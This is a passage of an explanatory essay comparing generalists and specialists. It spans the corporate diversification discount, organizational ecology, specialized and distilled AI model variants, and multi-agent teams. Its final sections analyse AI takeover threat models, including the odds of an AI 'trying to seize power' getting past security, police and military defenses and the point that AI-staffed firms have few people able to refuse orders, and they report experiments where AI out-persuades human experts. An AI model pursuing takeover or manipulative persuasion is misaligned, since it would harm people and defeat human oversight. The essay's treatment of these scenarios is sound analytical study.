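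The definition of a segment is a problem because companies have a lot of freedom in how they divide their accounts. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, replaced the companies' reported segments with business units built from census data on individual establishments, such as factories and offices. The same sample of firms had a discount when she used the reported segments and a premium when she used the census units.

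Other evidence suggests that breadth does some damage. *Does diversification destroy value?* avoids the problem of firms choosing whether to diversify by studying changes in diversity that came from outside the firm. For example, if investment surges in one industry but not in another, a firm that operates in both becomes more diverse. Such increases in diversity were associated with lower firm value, which is consistent with headquarters investing less well when its divisions need different amounts of money. Evidence from how firms invest is less conclusive. Graham and colleagues cite work by Judith Chevalier on pairs of firms that later merged. The investment patterns that economists usually attribute to subsidies between divisions predated the mergers, when neither firm could have subsidized the other.

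### Large old firms and small young ones

Economists still find a diversification discount in newer data. *Accounting Conservatism, Corporate Diversification and Firm Value* reports that diversification reduced the value of listed American firms from 2000 to 2017. Hund, Monk and Tice argue in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching* that such results come from comparing diversified firms with poorly matched focused firms.

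Hund and colleagues used 102,497 yearly observations from 1977 to 2016, compared with Berger and Ofek's 15,287. Using the standard method, they too found a discount of about 11%. But the diversified firms had on average about 15 times the sales of the focused firms they were compared with, and were about 3.5 times as old. Investors pay more per dollar of sales for small, young firms, probably because they expect them to grow. A firm with sales of $400 million is typically valued at 1.60 times its sales, and one with $200 million at 1.78 times. Valuing the larger firm as two of the smaller ones therefore produces a discount of ln(1.60/1.78), or about 11%, whatever the firm does.

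To check this, they replaced each diversified firm with a focused firm of similar size and ran a similar calculation. These single-business firms showed a discount of 10.6%, compared with 15.2% for the diversified firms. Most of the difference came from small diversified firms. Among those with sales above about $250 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

They then sorted all firms by sales and age and compared each diversified firm with the median focused firm of similar size and age. Diversified firms now had a small premium, which became insignificant once they controlled for other differences between the firms. Diversified firms' daily share returns were also more than twice as correlated with those of the new comparison firms as with those of the old ones, which is some evidence that the new match is better.

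This comparison is closer to a matched one, because both firms have the same total sales, which the diversified firm spreads over several industries. But diversification may have changed the total sales on which the firms are matched. A company that reached $2 billion in sales by buying other companies may have little in common with one that grew as large in a single industry.

Hund and colleagues also repeated Villalonga's comparison of firms that were equally likely to diversify, using a much larger sample, and the discount hardly changed. If they are right, the choice to diversify explains less of the discount than economists thought in the early 2000s, and differences in size and age explain more.

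### Six decades of studies

Schommer and colleagues combined 267 studies of diversification and performance, some based on share prices and others on profits or growth. The table gives the average correlation between diversification and performance, by the decade in which the data were collected. Unrelated diversification means moving into a very different industry.

| Decade of data | Related diversification | Unrelated diversification |
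|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 1980s | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| 1990s | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 2000 or later | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Even the largest of these correlations, −0.15, is weak, because it means that differences in diversification account for about 2% of the variation in performance. Across all periods, the correlation for unrelated diversification was −0.07, and for related diversification it did not differ significantly from zero.

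Textbooks commonly describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which a little diversification helps and a lot hurts, and Ahuja and Novelli (2017) think the research as a whole supports this. Schommer and colleagues think the downward side of the curve has become flatter. They suggest that shareholders and competitors forced the worst-run conglomerates to break up, so recent studies mostly cover firms that are good at managing many businesses. Firms did become less diversified across unrelated industries over the period, though the trend is only weakly significant.

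If that explanation is correct, the figure for recent decades describes survivors, so it would be a poor guide for a focused firm considering a move into an unfamiliar industry. The recent figure is also uncertain, since it rests on 13 results and its 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.03) includes the 1990s value.

### When breadth pays

Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu argue that diversified firms are more useful where outside markets work badly. Many large companies in emerging economies belong to *business groups*, sets of legally separate companies under common control, such as India's Tata group. Where banks lend cautiously, trained managers are scarce and courts are slow, a group can finance its own new companies, move experienced managers between them and let them use its trusted name. Khanna and Palepu call these gaps "institutional voids". In a 2000 study of India, they found that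 companies' performance first declined as their group became more diversified and then improved. Companies in the most diversified groups did better than independent ones.

Khanna and Palepu's argument implies that the advantage should fade as markets improve. Schommer and colleagues describe research on six Asian countries in which diversification improved performance only in the least developed economies and harmed it in more developed ones. Their own results support the argument only in part. Unrelated diversification did slightly worse in countries with higher incomes, but after they controlled for income, it also did worse in the group made up mainly of developing countries than in the United States and other English-speaking countries.

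A financial crisis can make outside finance scarce even in a rich country. Hund and colleagues discuss work by Venkat Kuppuswamy and Belén Villalonga, who found that diversification became more valuable during the crisis of 2007–2009. A conglomerate could move cash between divisions when focused firms struggled to borrow. Hund and colleagues found the same rise using both their own measure and the standard one. Over the full 40 years, however, the standard measure makes diversification look most valuable during the dot-com boom, when money was easy to raise. Their own measure shows diversification as least valuable in the boom and most valuable in the recession, which makes more sense if the benefit comes from internal finance.

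In both situations, the generalist wins because the specialist lacks resources it would have in a better market. A focused firm with the same access to money and managers might still do the job better.

### Generalist and specialist organizations

In the field now called organizational ecology, sociologists study the same question by looking at which organizations survive. In 1977 Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied Levins's theory of fitness sets to the niche width, or breadth, of organizations. A generalist has to maintain spare capacity, such as staff and equipment it needs only under some conditions, and a specialist avoids that expense.

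Hannan and Freeman predicted that whether specialists or generalists do better depends on how long each set of conditions lasts. If conditions change often and bad spells are short, a specialist can survive each one, while a generalist pays for its spare capacity all the time. If bad spells are long and severe, the specialist may run out of money before conditions improve. They found broad support for this in a 1983 study of Californian restaurants. They also suggested that specialist organizations could form a federation, so that some part of it would do well whatever happened. This federation is an organizational version of Levins's mixture of specialized types, and a conglomerate with independent divisions resembles it.

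Glenn Carroll asked in 1985 why small specialists often multiply in industries that a few large generalists dominate. His theory, called *resource partitioning*, starts from a market with many customers who want roughly the same thing and a smaller number with unusual tastes. When several generalists compete, they target different customers to avoid one another, and together they cover much of the market. Economies of scale then drive some of them out. The survivors move toward the mainstream customers, where they can sell the most, and leave customers with unusual tastes to specialists.

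Carroll tested the theory on American local newspapers. As the market became more concentrated, specialist papers, such as those for one neighborhood or ethnic community, became less likely to fail. He and Anand Swaminathan later used the theory to explain the rise of microbreweries in an American beer industry dominated by a few mass producers.

These specialists can survive without beating the generalist at its main business, because serving their customers isn't worth the generalist's trouble. They would lose this protection if the generalist found a cheap way to tailor its product. Specialists can also hurt generalists. Schommer and colleagues cite research which found that diversified firms lost their earlier advantage in an industry as competition among its specialized firms increased.

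### Firm value and performance at each task

A firm's value combines the results of all its businesses. In the first example, the firm was worth 290, although its divisions had imputed values of 150 and 180. The first division might be worth 170, well above a typical focused rival, and the second only 120. The discount would be the same if both divisions were mediocre.

Share prices also reflect the return that investors demand. Suppose two firms are each expected to earn $10 million a year forever. If investors require a 10% return from the first, it is worth $100 million. If they require 11.5% from the second, it is worth $87 million, a 13% discount even though it earns just as much. Graham and colleagues cite an estimate that higher required returns account for about a third of the diversification discount.

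The economist Antoinette Schoar measured performance more directly in a 2002 study of American factories. At any given time, the plants of conglomerates were more productive than those of single-business firms. But when a firm diversified, its overall productivity fell. The plants it acquired improved, while its existing plants got worse. Schoar called this the "new toy" effect, because managers seemed to shift their attention from the old businesses to the new one. She also found that conglomerates paid higher wages, which may help explain how they could have productive plants but low share prices.

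The decline in existing plants is the clearest sign in this research that breadth can make a firm worse at its original task. The cause appears to be that senior managers have limited attention, so the loss might be smaller in a firm that can add capable managers as fast as it adds businesses and can coordinate them.

The standard measure of excess value compares a diversified firm with the median focused firm in each of its industries. A conglomerate with no discount is about as valuable, for its sales, as a set of typical specialists, but it may not lead any of its industries. To learn whether breadth reduces peak performance, we would have to compare each division with the best specialist in its industry.

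## Specialized variants made from one general model

A developer can get both breadth and peak skill from a general model by specializing copies of it. Training produces a file of parameters, which the developer can copy at almost no cost and then train further, one copy in tax law and another in chemistry. Each specialized copy, or *variant*, can lose some of its other skills without harm, because another variant still has them. An organism can't copy itself this way, since its offspring don't inherit what it has learned. The closest natural parallel is inside a body, where liver cells and nerve cells share the same DNA but specialize differently.

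In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy staffed by computer emulations of human brains. Employers would train an emulation once and copy it as often as they had work for it, so most workers would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines a company that copies its best AI engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and assigns the copies to a thousand projects. A central AI would keep producing specialized copies and absorbing what they learned. Patel says he is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

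A company can justify spending more to train a model it will copy, because the expense is spread across the copies. If it spends $1 million to train a tax specialist and runs 10,000 copies, the training costs $100 per copy. A university has to teach each human tax lawyer separately. Patel expects specialized copies to differ mainly in complex skills, not in factual knowledge, because facts take little storage. He points out that a model with 7 billion parameters already contains more knowledge of both physics and plumbing than any non-expert has.

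### Ways to specialize a copy

The cheapest way to specialize a model is to change what it reads and leave its parameters alone. A company can give one copy a job description, its procedures and some worked examples, much as Medprompt gave GPT-4 worked medical examples. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one model with a library of such instructions, called skills, could approximate a team of separate agents while using far fewer tokens. But the model got worse at picking the right skill once the library passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse with others. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped.

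Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, usually by training the model to imitate good examples from the field. Reinforcement learning on one domain doesn't need such examples, so the model can discover methods that nobody has demonstrated. Both can change the model a lot and make it forget other skills.

A *low-rank adapter* is a smaller change. Much of a neural network consists of matrices, tables of parameters that turn one list of numbers into another. The developer freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the new output is

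Wx + B(Ax).

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it has 16,777,216 parameters. In a rank-16 adapter, A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those back to 4,096. Together, A and B have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% as many as W.

A model with 200 such matrices, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 6.7 gigabytes, so a thousand fully fine-tuned variants need 6.7 terabytes. A thousand adapters need about 52 gigabytes and can share one copy of the base model. Training an adapter also takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, but the saving in computation is smaller because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

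A rank-16 adapter can respond to only 16 combinations of the 4,096 inputs. That is probably enough to teach a model a company's document format, but perhaps not a large body of new knowledge. A developer can raise the rank, but this adds parameters to train. A rank-256 adapter has 12.5% as many parameters as the full matrix.

### Distilling specialists into one model

Separate variants are awkward to use when a request needs several skills, and a variant can become very bad at tasks it is no longer trained on. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant trained on science and mathematics that scored 15.9 on finding the right place to click on a screen, compared with 51.3 for the general model it came from.

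AI laboratories have therefore started to distill their specialists back into a single model. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains its method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model of that name. It fine-tuned specialists from one pretrained base for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general work with tools, software engineering with tools, and web search. The method also covered writing and general question answering. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then produced training examples for the final model.

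According to the report, models trained on those examples were "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively removed the gap. The report gives no figures for the gap.

For its next model, DeepSeek changed how the specialists teach. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the student writes its own answers, and a specialist in the relevant field supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces

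Σ wᵢ D(student, teacherᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D = Σ s(v) ln(s(v)/t(v)).

Here s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. If the student gives "5" and "6" 50% each and the mathematics teacher gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. If the student's probabilities change to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04.

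Because the student writes the answers, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's polished solutions might never include. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and dropped the reinforcement learning stage that had trained V3.2 on all its domains together. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni was also made by distilling specialists into a generalist, according to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026).

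*SEAgent*, the system that learns to operate software by trial and error, allows a comparison with direct general training. Its developers tested it on five programs, including a code editor, an image editor and a word processor.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3% |
| One generalist, trained directly on all five programs | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, each tested on its own program | 32.2% |
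| Specialists distilled into one model, then trained on all five | 34.5% |
| Humans | 74.5% |

The specialists beat the directly trained generalist on four of the five programs. The distilled model learned from 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts and outperformed them on every program. But it also had a further round of reinforcement learning, which the specialists didn't get. A generalist that only imitated successful attempts scored 27.9%, so the extra round probably accounts for much of the final model's lead. The specialists might have improved with another round too.

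### How much skill the combined model loses

Chang and colleagues measured the remaining gap with models that handle both images and text. They trained five specialists from one general model with 30 billion parameters and then combined them in two steps. First, they averaged the specialists' parameters. In simplified form, the starting point was

base + ⅕ × (sum of the five specialists' changes to the base).

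This took no training. They then distilled the specialists into the averaged model for 50 updates. The table compares the result with the specialist in each field and with one model fine-tuned on data pooled from all five.

| Field | Specialist | Trained on pooled data | Averaged only | Averaged and distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 72.9 | 64.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Questions about images | 66.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
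| Documents and charts | 79.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a screen | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Understanding physical surroundings | 56.0 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 70.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

The combined model averaged 1.1 points below the specialists. The original model averaged 58.1, and the combined model kept about 91% of the gain from specialization. It trailed the specialists by up to 1.9 points in four fields and led in the fifth.

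All these models are the same size, so comparing them gives a good estimate of how much performance a model loses to breadth when it can't grow. Their training isn't equal, though, because the combined model benefits from the training of all five specialists. Unequal training also partly explains the low score of the pooled-data model, which had no reinforcement learning, while the specialists did. When Chang and colleagues gave it the same 50 updates of distillation, it reached 69.0, less than a point behind the combined model.

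DeepSeek's figures seem to show a larger gap. Speciale, a variant DeepSeek trained only on reasoning, had a rating of 2701 on Codeforces programming contests, compared with 2386 for the general V3.2. In a mathematics competition from February 2025, Speciale scored 99.2% and V3.2 scored 92.5%. But Speciale wrote about 77,000 tokens per programming problem, while V3.2 wrote 42,000. DeepSeek had trained the general model to give shorter answers, which are cheaper and faster, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from breadth.

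### Practice and feedback for each specialty

A developer can copy a model instantly, but each variant still needs training material, and training in one field may not be enough for another. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on coding and web search alone didn't improve an earlier model, V3.2-Exp, on three benchmarks of general tool use. Training on a wide range of invented tool-use tasks brought large gains.

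To get those tasks, DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 small practice environments. For each one, the agent filled a database, wrote tools to search it, and made up a problem and a program to check the answer. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip that never repeats a restaurant and stays within a budget that depends on the hotel's price. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check, unlike a litigation strategy, which is also hard to check and may take years to produce a result in court.

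When no program can check the work, developers often use another model as the judge, and a poor judge can keep the training from working. *SEAgent* compared two judges while training a specialist for a code editor. Before training, the specialist completed 13.0% of its tasks. Reinforcement learning lowered that to 11.6% with an off-the-shelf model as the judge, but raised it to 34.8% with a model trained for judging. In a separate test on professional and office software, about 26% of the successes reported by the off-the-shelf model were real, compared with 69% of those reported by the trained judge.

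Fields with fast, reliable feedback should therefore get good variants first.

### The cost of running the copies

Patel argues that once AI can do a job, the cost of filling it falls to the cost of the computation, which can still be high. DeepSeek's V3.2 report puts the rental price of one of its chips at $2 an hour. At that price, running 10,000 copies nonstop for a year, with one chip each, would cost about $175 million. Whether that is cheap depends on how much work each copy does in an hour.

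Specializing a model to the highest level also takes substantial resources. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Developers have to repeat at least part of the work for each new base model.

Running many large variants is wasteful if customers use some of them only rarely. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so ten fully fine-tuned variants would have 16 trillion, and a server would have to keep each variant loaded or fetch it on request. Adapters and distillation into a single model both avoid most of this problem, so developers have a reason to accept the loss of a point or so.

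### Errors the copies share

Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so they are poor at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose that five advisers each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err together:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Suppose five models built from the same general model each get 20% of questions wrong, and their answers are combined by majority vote. If they always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help and the error rate stays at 20%. If all five get the same 10% of questions wrong because of something they learned in pretraining, but their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more models with the same shared errors can't bring that below 10%.

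Training the copies in different fields may remove some of their shared errors. A chemistry variant could spot a false claim about solvents that a legal variant would accept. But mistakes that neither field's training corrects will remain in both variants. Distillation can also spread errors, because the student model learns its teachers' mistakes along with their skills. A company that replaces many independent advisers with variants of one model could therefore make fewer mistakes on average but repeat the same mistake wherever it uses them.

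### When a team of agents beats one

Variants need to coordinate when a single project requires more than one of them, but not when they do unrelated jobs, such as doing a customer's taxes and testing solvents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single AI agents with teams of agents built from the same model. It covered nine models and six kinds of task, and gave both sides the same tools and instructions and a similar computing budget. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, some did both, and in some the agents worked separately before a program combined their answers. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

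| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent on software engineering tasks, and on command-line tasks teams ranged from 2% better to 19% worse.

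Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could investigate different sources at the same time, but the steps of the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Their messages used up effort that the task needed.

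Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, rather than how often teams failed tasks. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

The study also suggests a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The number comes from a statistical model in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

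0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. This reaches zero at z = 0.17, or about 45%. Office tasks are a mild exception, since the best team there improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer it as a practical guide and not a general law.

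Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another AI model playing the customer. The AI team had a coordinator who talked to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy, all copies of one model with different instructions. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points below a single agent's (95% confidence interval: 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would win, it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

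Part of that loss came from the team's design. The coordinator wasn't given the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the coordinator's instructions to change a record. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. The choice of simulated customer also affected the results, and in one case replacing it turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team.

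Patel expects future copies to avoid most misunderstandings by exchanging their internal calculations instead of words. He also mentions that something like words could still be useful, because having to compress an idea into a short message can make it clearer.

Neither experiment used agents trained separately for their roles, so both measured the downside of coordination without the extra skill that would justify it. A team of trained variants could do better, especially where one general agent lacks a skill the project needs. But it would compete with a distilled model like the one Chang and colleagues built, which came within about a point of its specialists and doesn't require coordination between agents.

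## One AI against specialized human institutions

In AI risk scenarios where one general AI outcompetes human institutions, the AI, including its copies and variants, has to outdo not only any individual but also organizations whose members specialize, pool what they know and can buy AI of their own.

### A society with its own tools

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the idea that an AI smarter than any person would therefore overpower humanity. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from knowledge and trade that other people built up. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people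 several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

Grace grants that AI systems can read most of what humanity has written down, and guesses that they would coordinate better than people do. But people learn some things only by working with others, and some knowledge exists only in the design of a factory. An AI's power would also depend on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold office. If its earnings go to its owners, the AI gains little, but a law firm could still lose clients to those owners.

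This objection is strong against one AI somewhat smarter than a person, but weaker against a model that runs as a million copies, because the copies could together do as much thinking as a large institution. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labor matters and considers its size an open question.

Grace also points out that humans can use AI too. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 with an image generator. She expects the AI to keep some advantage, because an AI that knows the final goal can make better choices at every step, and because using a separate tool takes effort. That effort, like the effort of reaching for a calculator, matters for quick, minor tasks but not for a major decision that takes weeks.

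One reader replied that if AI is better than a person, two AIs are better than a person with an AI. This reply fits chess, where a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. It concedes the point about chess but expects few real-world tasks to be similar, because speed seldom matters so much and many outcomes are partly unpredictable. Tools therefore protect people only where a person still adds something, and only if the AI's owner doesn't keep a much better model for itself.

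### Gains from specialization

Critics in online debates about AI risk argue that to take control of the world, an AI would have to be among the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, research and running large organizations. Hardly any human is in the top 0.1% at even two of these, and the critics expect the same of AI systems. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner.

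Defenders of the scenario answer that new general models have tended to improve at nearly everything at once, while a person usually improves in one or two fields at a time. Some critics accept that one AI may eventually beat every human at every task, but expect specialized AIs to beat that AI.

Institutions gain from specialization because people get better at what they practice, but someone then has to coordinate the specialists. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) argue that the cost of coordination limits specialization more often than the size of the market, which Adam Smith and many later economists considered the main limit. As a team grows, misunderstandings multiply, and members have more reason to shirk because each gets a smaller share of the output. Any one member can also hold up the rest.

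In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires many tasks, which a team of n identical workers divides equally. Workers with fewer tasks have more time to master each one, so output per worker before coordination costs is

A × H^γ × n^θ,

where H is general knowledge and A, γ and θ are positive constants. Net output per worker is this amount minus a coordination cost that rises with n. The team should stop growing when another member would add as much to the cost per worker as to the output per worker.

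Suppose that output per worker is 10√n and the coordination cost per worker is n − 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Best team size | Output per worker | Coordination cost | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Team | 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| Team, coordination costs halved | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Team, knowledge doubles output | 100 | 200 | 99 | 101 |

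The last row illustrates Becker and Murphy's prediction that specialization increases as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15% of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote.

In the model, workers specialize only because each has limited time to learn. The growth of knowledge forces people to specialize, but it puts less pressure on AI to do so because developers can copy a trained model.

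### Institutions as generalists

A state or a large company is a generalist made of specialists. A government runs courts, hospitals and an army, although no single official is the best judge, surgeon and general. It can also tax and regulate people who are better at their work than any of its employees. The argument that specialists outperform generalists therefore counts against an AI that must do everything itself, but much less against one whose owner can hire specialists or connect it to specialized programs.

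Grace makes a related point by rewriting the argument for AI catastrophe to be about corporations. A large corporation can do far more than any individual, and its goals differ from humanity's, yet people don't generally think corporations will end the human race. One could reply that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. Grace answers that the argument about AI would then have to depend on this difference. The difference may matter, since a company staffed almost entirely by copies of one model would have few employees who could refuse an order or report a crime.

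### Winning without being the best

A general AI can be worse than specialists at every task and still produce more per worker than a team of them. In the example above, each member of the 25-person team produces 50 and loses 24 to coordination, leaving 26. An AI that did every task 55% as well as the specialists, but did the whole job itself, would produce 27.5 and lose nothing to coordination.

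This comparison favors the AI, because copies that share a project also have to coordinate. Human teams can use AI to reduce the output they lose to coordination. If that halved the loss, each worker's net output would be 50.5, about the same as that of an AI that equaled the original specialists at everything.

Generalists also have an advantage when people don't know which specialist they need, as Kaura noted. Becker and Murphy point out that most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease, because parents often can't tell what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists. A business owner whose problem might be legal, financial or technical could prefer a general AI for the same reason.

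A single weakness can still cause failure. Becker and Murphy assume that a product is only as good as its worst-performed task, so effort on the other tasks can't make up for it. A drug company that finds excellent molecules but can't run clinical trials has no approved drug to sell. Usually an organization can pay someone else to do the missing task, but this doesn't work if nobody sells that service or if an opponent can attack the weak point, as in a war.

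### Five contests

Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of beating each of five specialists. If it must beat all five and the results are independent, its chance of success is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

To have an 80% chance of winning all five, the AI would need about a 96% chance in each if the results were independent. But they may all depend on the same underlying ability, in which case the AI might win all of them or none. The table compares these two extremes.

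| Contests the AI must win | Independent results | Perfectly correlated results |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 80% |
| At least four | 74% | 80% |
| At least three | 94% | 80% |
| At least one | 99.97% | 80% |

Correlation between contest outcomes helps an AI that must win every contest and hurts one that needs only a single win. Outcomes are probably partly correlated. Suppose an AI faces five contests. There is a 60% chance that it is very capable and wins each with probability 95%, and a 40% chance that it is less capable and wins each with probability 57.5%. Its average chance of winning a contest is 80%, and its chance of winning all five is 49%.

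Uneven skills make it harder to win every contest. An AI with a 95% chance in four contests and a 20% chance in the fifth also averages 80%, but it would win all five only 16% of the time. If it could choose one contest, it would win 95% of the time.

A company entering new markets can usually choose where to compete. It can sell legal services without having to beat the best drug company, and it can retreat from a market where it does badly. With two independent attempts at each of the five original contests, the chance of winning each at least once rises from 33% to 82%. An AI trying to seize power would have less freedom, because it might have to get past security, police and military defenses in the same attempt, and a failure would warn everyone else.

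### Professional work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, is the broadest direct comparison of general models with professionals. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the results without being told which came from a person, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

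The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. That is close to parity but below it, since a model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, and ties would bring its score above 50%. The result is old for this field, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the test, so newer models should do better.

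An institution can benefit from a model that usually loses these comparisons. Suppose an expert spends r hours reviewing the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the task from scratch in T hours. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

r + (1 − p)T.

With a one-hour review, a seven-hour task and p = 0.476, the expected time is about 4.7 hours, which saves one third. The review saves time on average whenever p exceeds r/T, which is about 14% here. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes bad work, which may be optimistic, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

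*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tests Grace's claim that the real rival is a person with AI. The study ran five freely downloadable models on the same 220 tasks and compared the results with the work of experts with and without AI. The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average. The strongest model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts.

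This supports Grace, but some of the experts' advantage may have come from their tools. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which may be better at these tasks than the other side's GLM 5.2. Running the Claude models alone on the same tasks would show how much the people added. An AI model also judged the results, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons that both assessed.

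GLM 5.2 took an average of 23 minutes per task and cost $1.92 to run. Where it equaled or beat an expert with AI, it needed about 84% less time. Customers who can tolerate some failures, or detect them easily, might choose the model even though the expert's work is better on average.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The strongest evidence that general models can beat specialists with long practice comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with nearly 19,000 text conversations involving about 6,900 people. In three of the experiments, a human or an AI tried to change a person's view on a British policy question. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

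The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

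| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came largely from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI did not have to argue better word for word to win, so a specialist who chooses words better could lose to a generalist that makes three times as many factual claims in the same conversation.

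In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither side had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

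The rules also excluded the kind of competitor Grace has in mind. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text, so they couldn't use AI to write their replies, and they couldn't type while waiting for an answer. They talked to strangers, so they lacked the trust that a doctor or friend may have. Voices and faces might also help people more than they help AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is too small a sacrifice to refute that prediction, but the results make it harder to assume that human persuaders are already near the limit of persuasion.

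### From tasks to institutions

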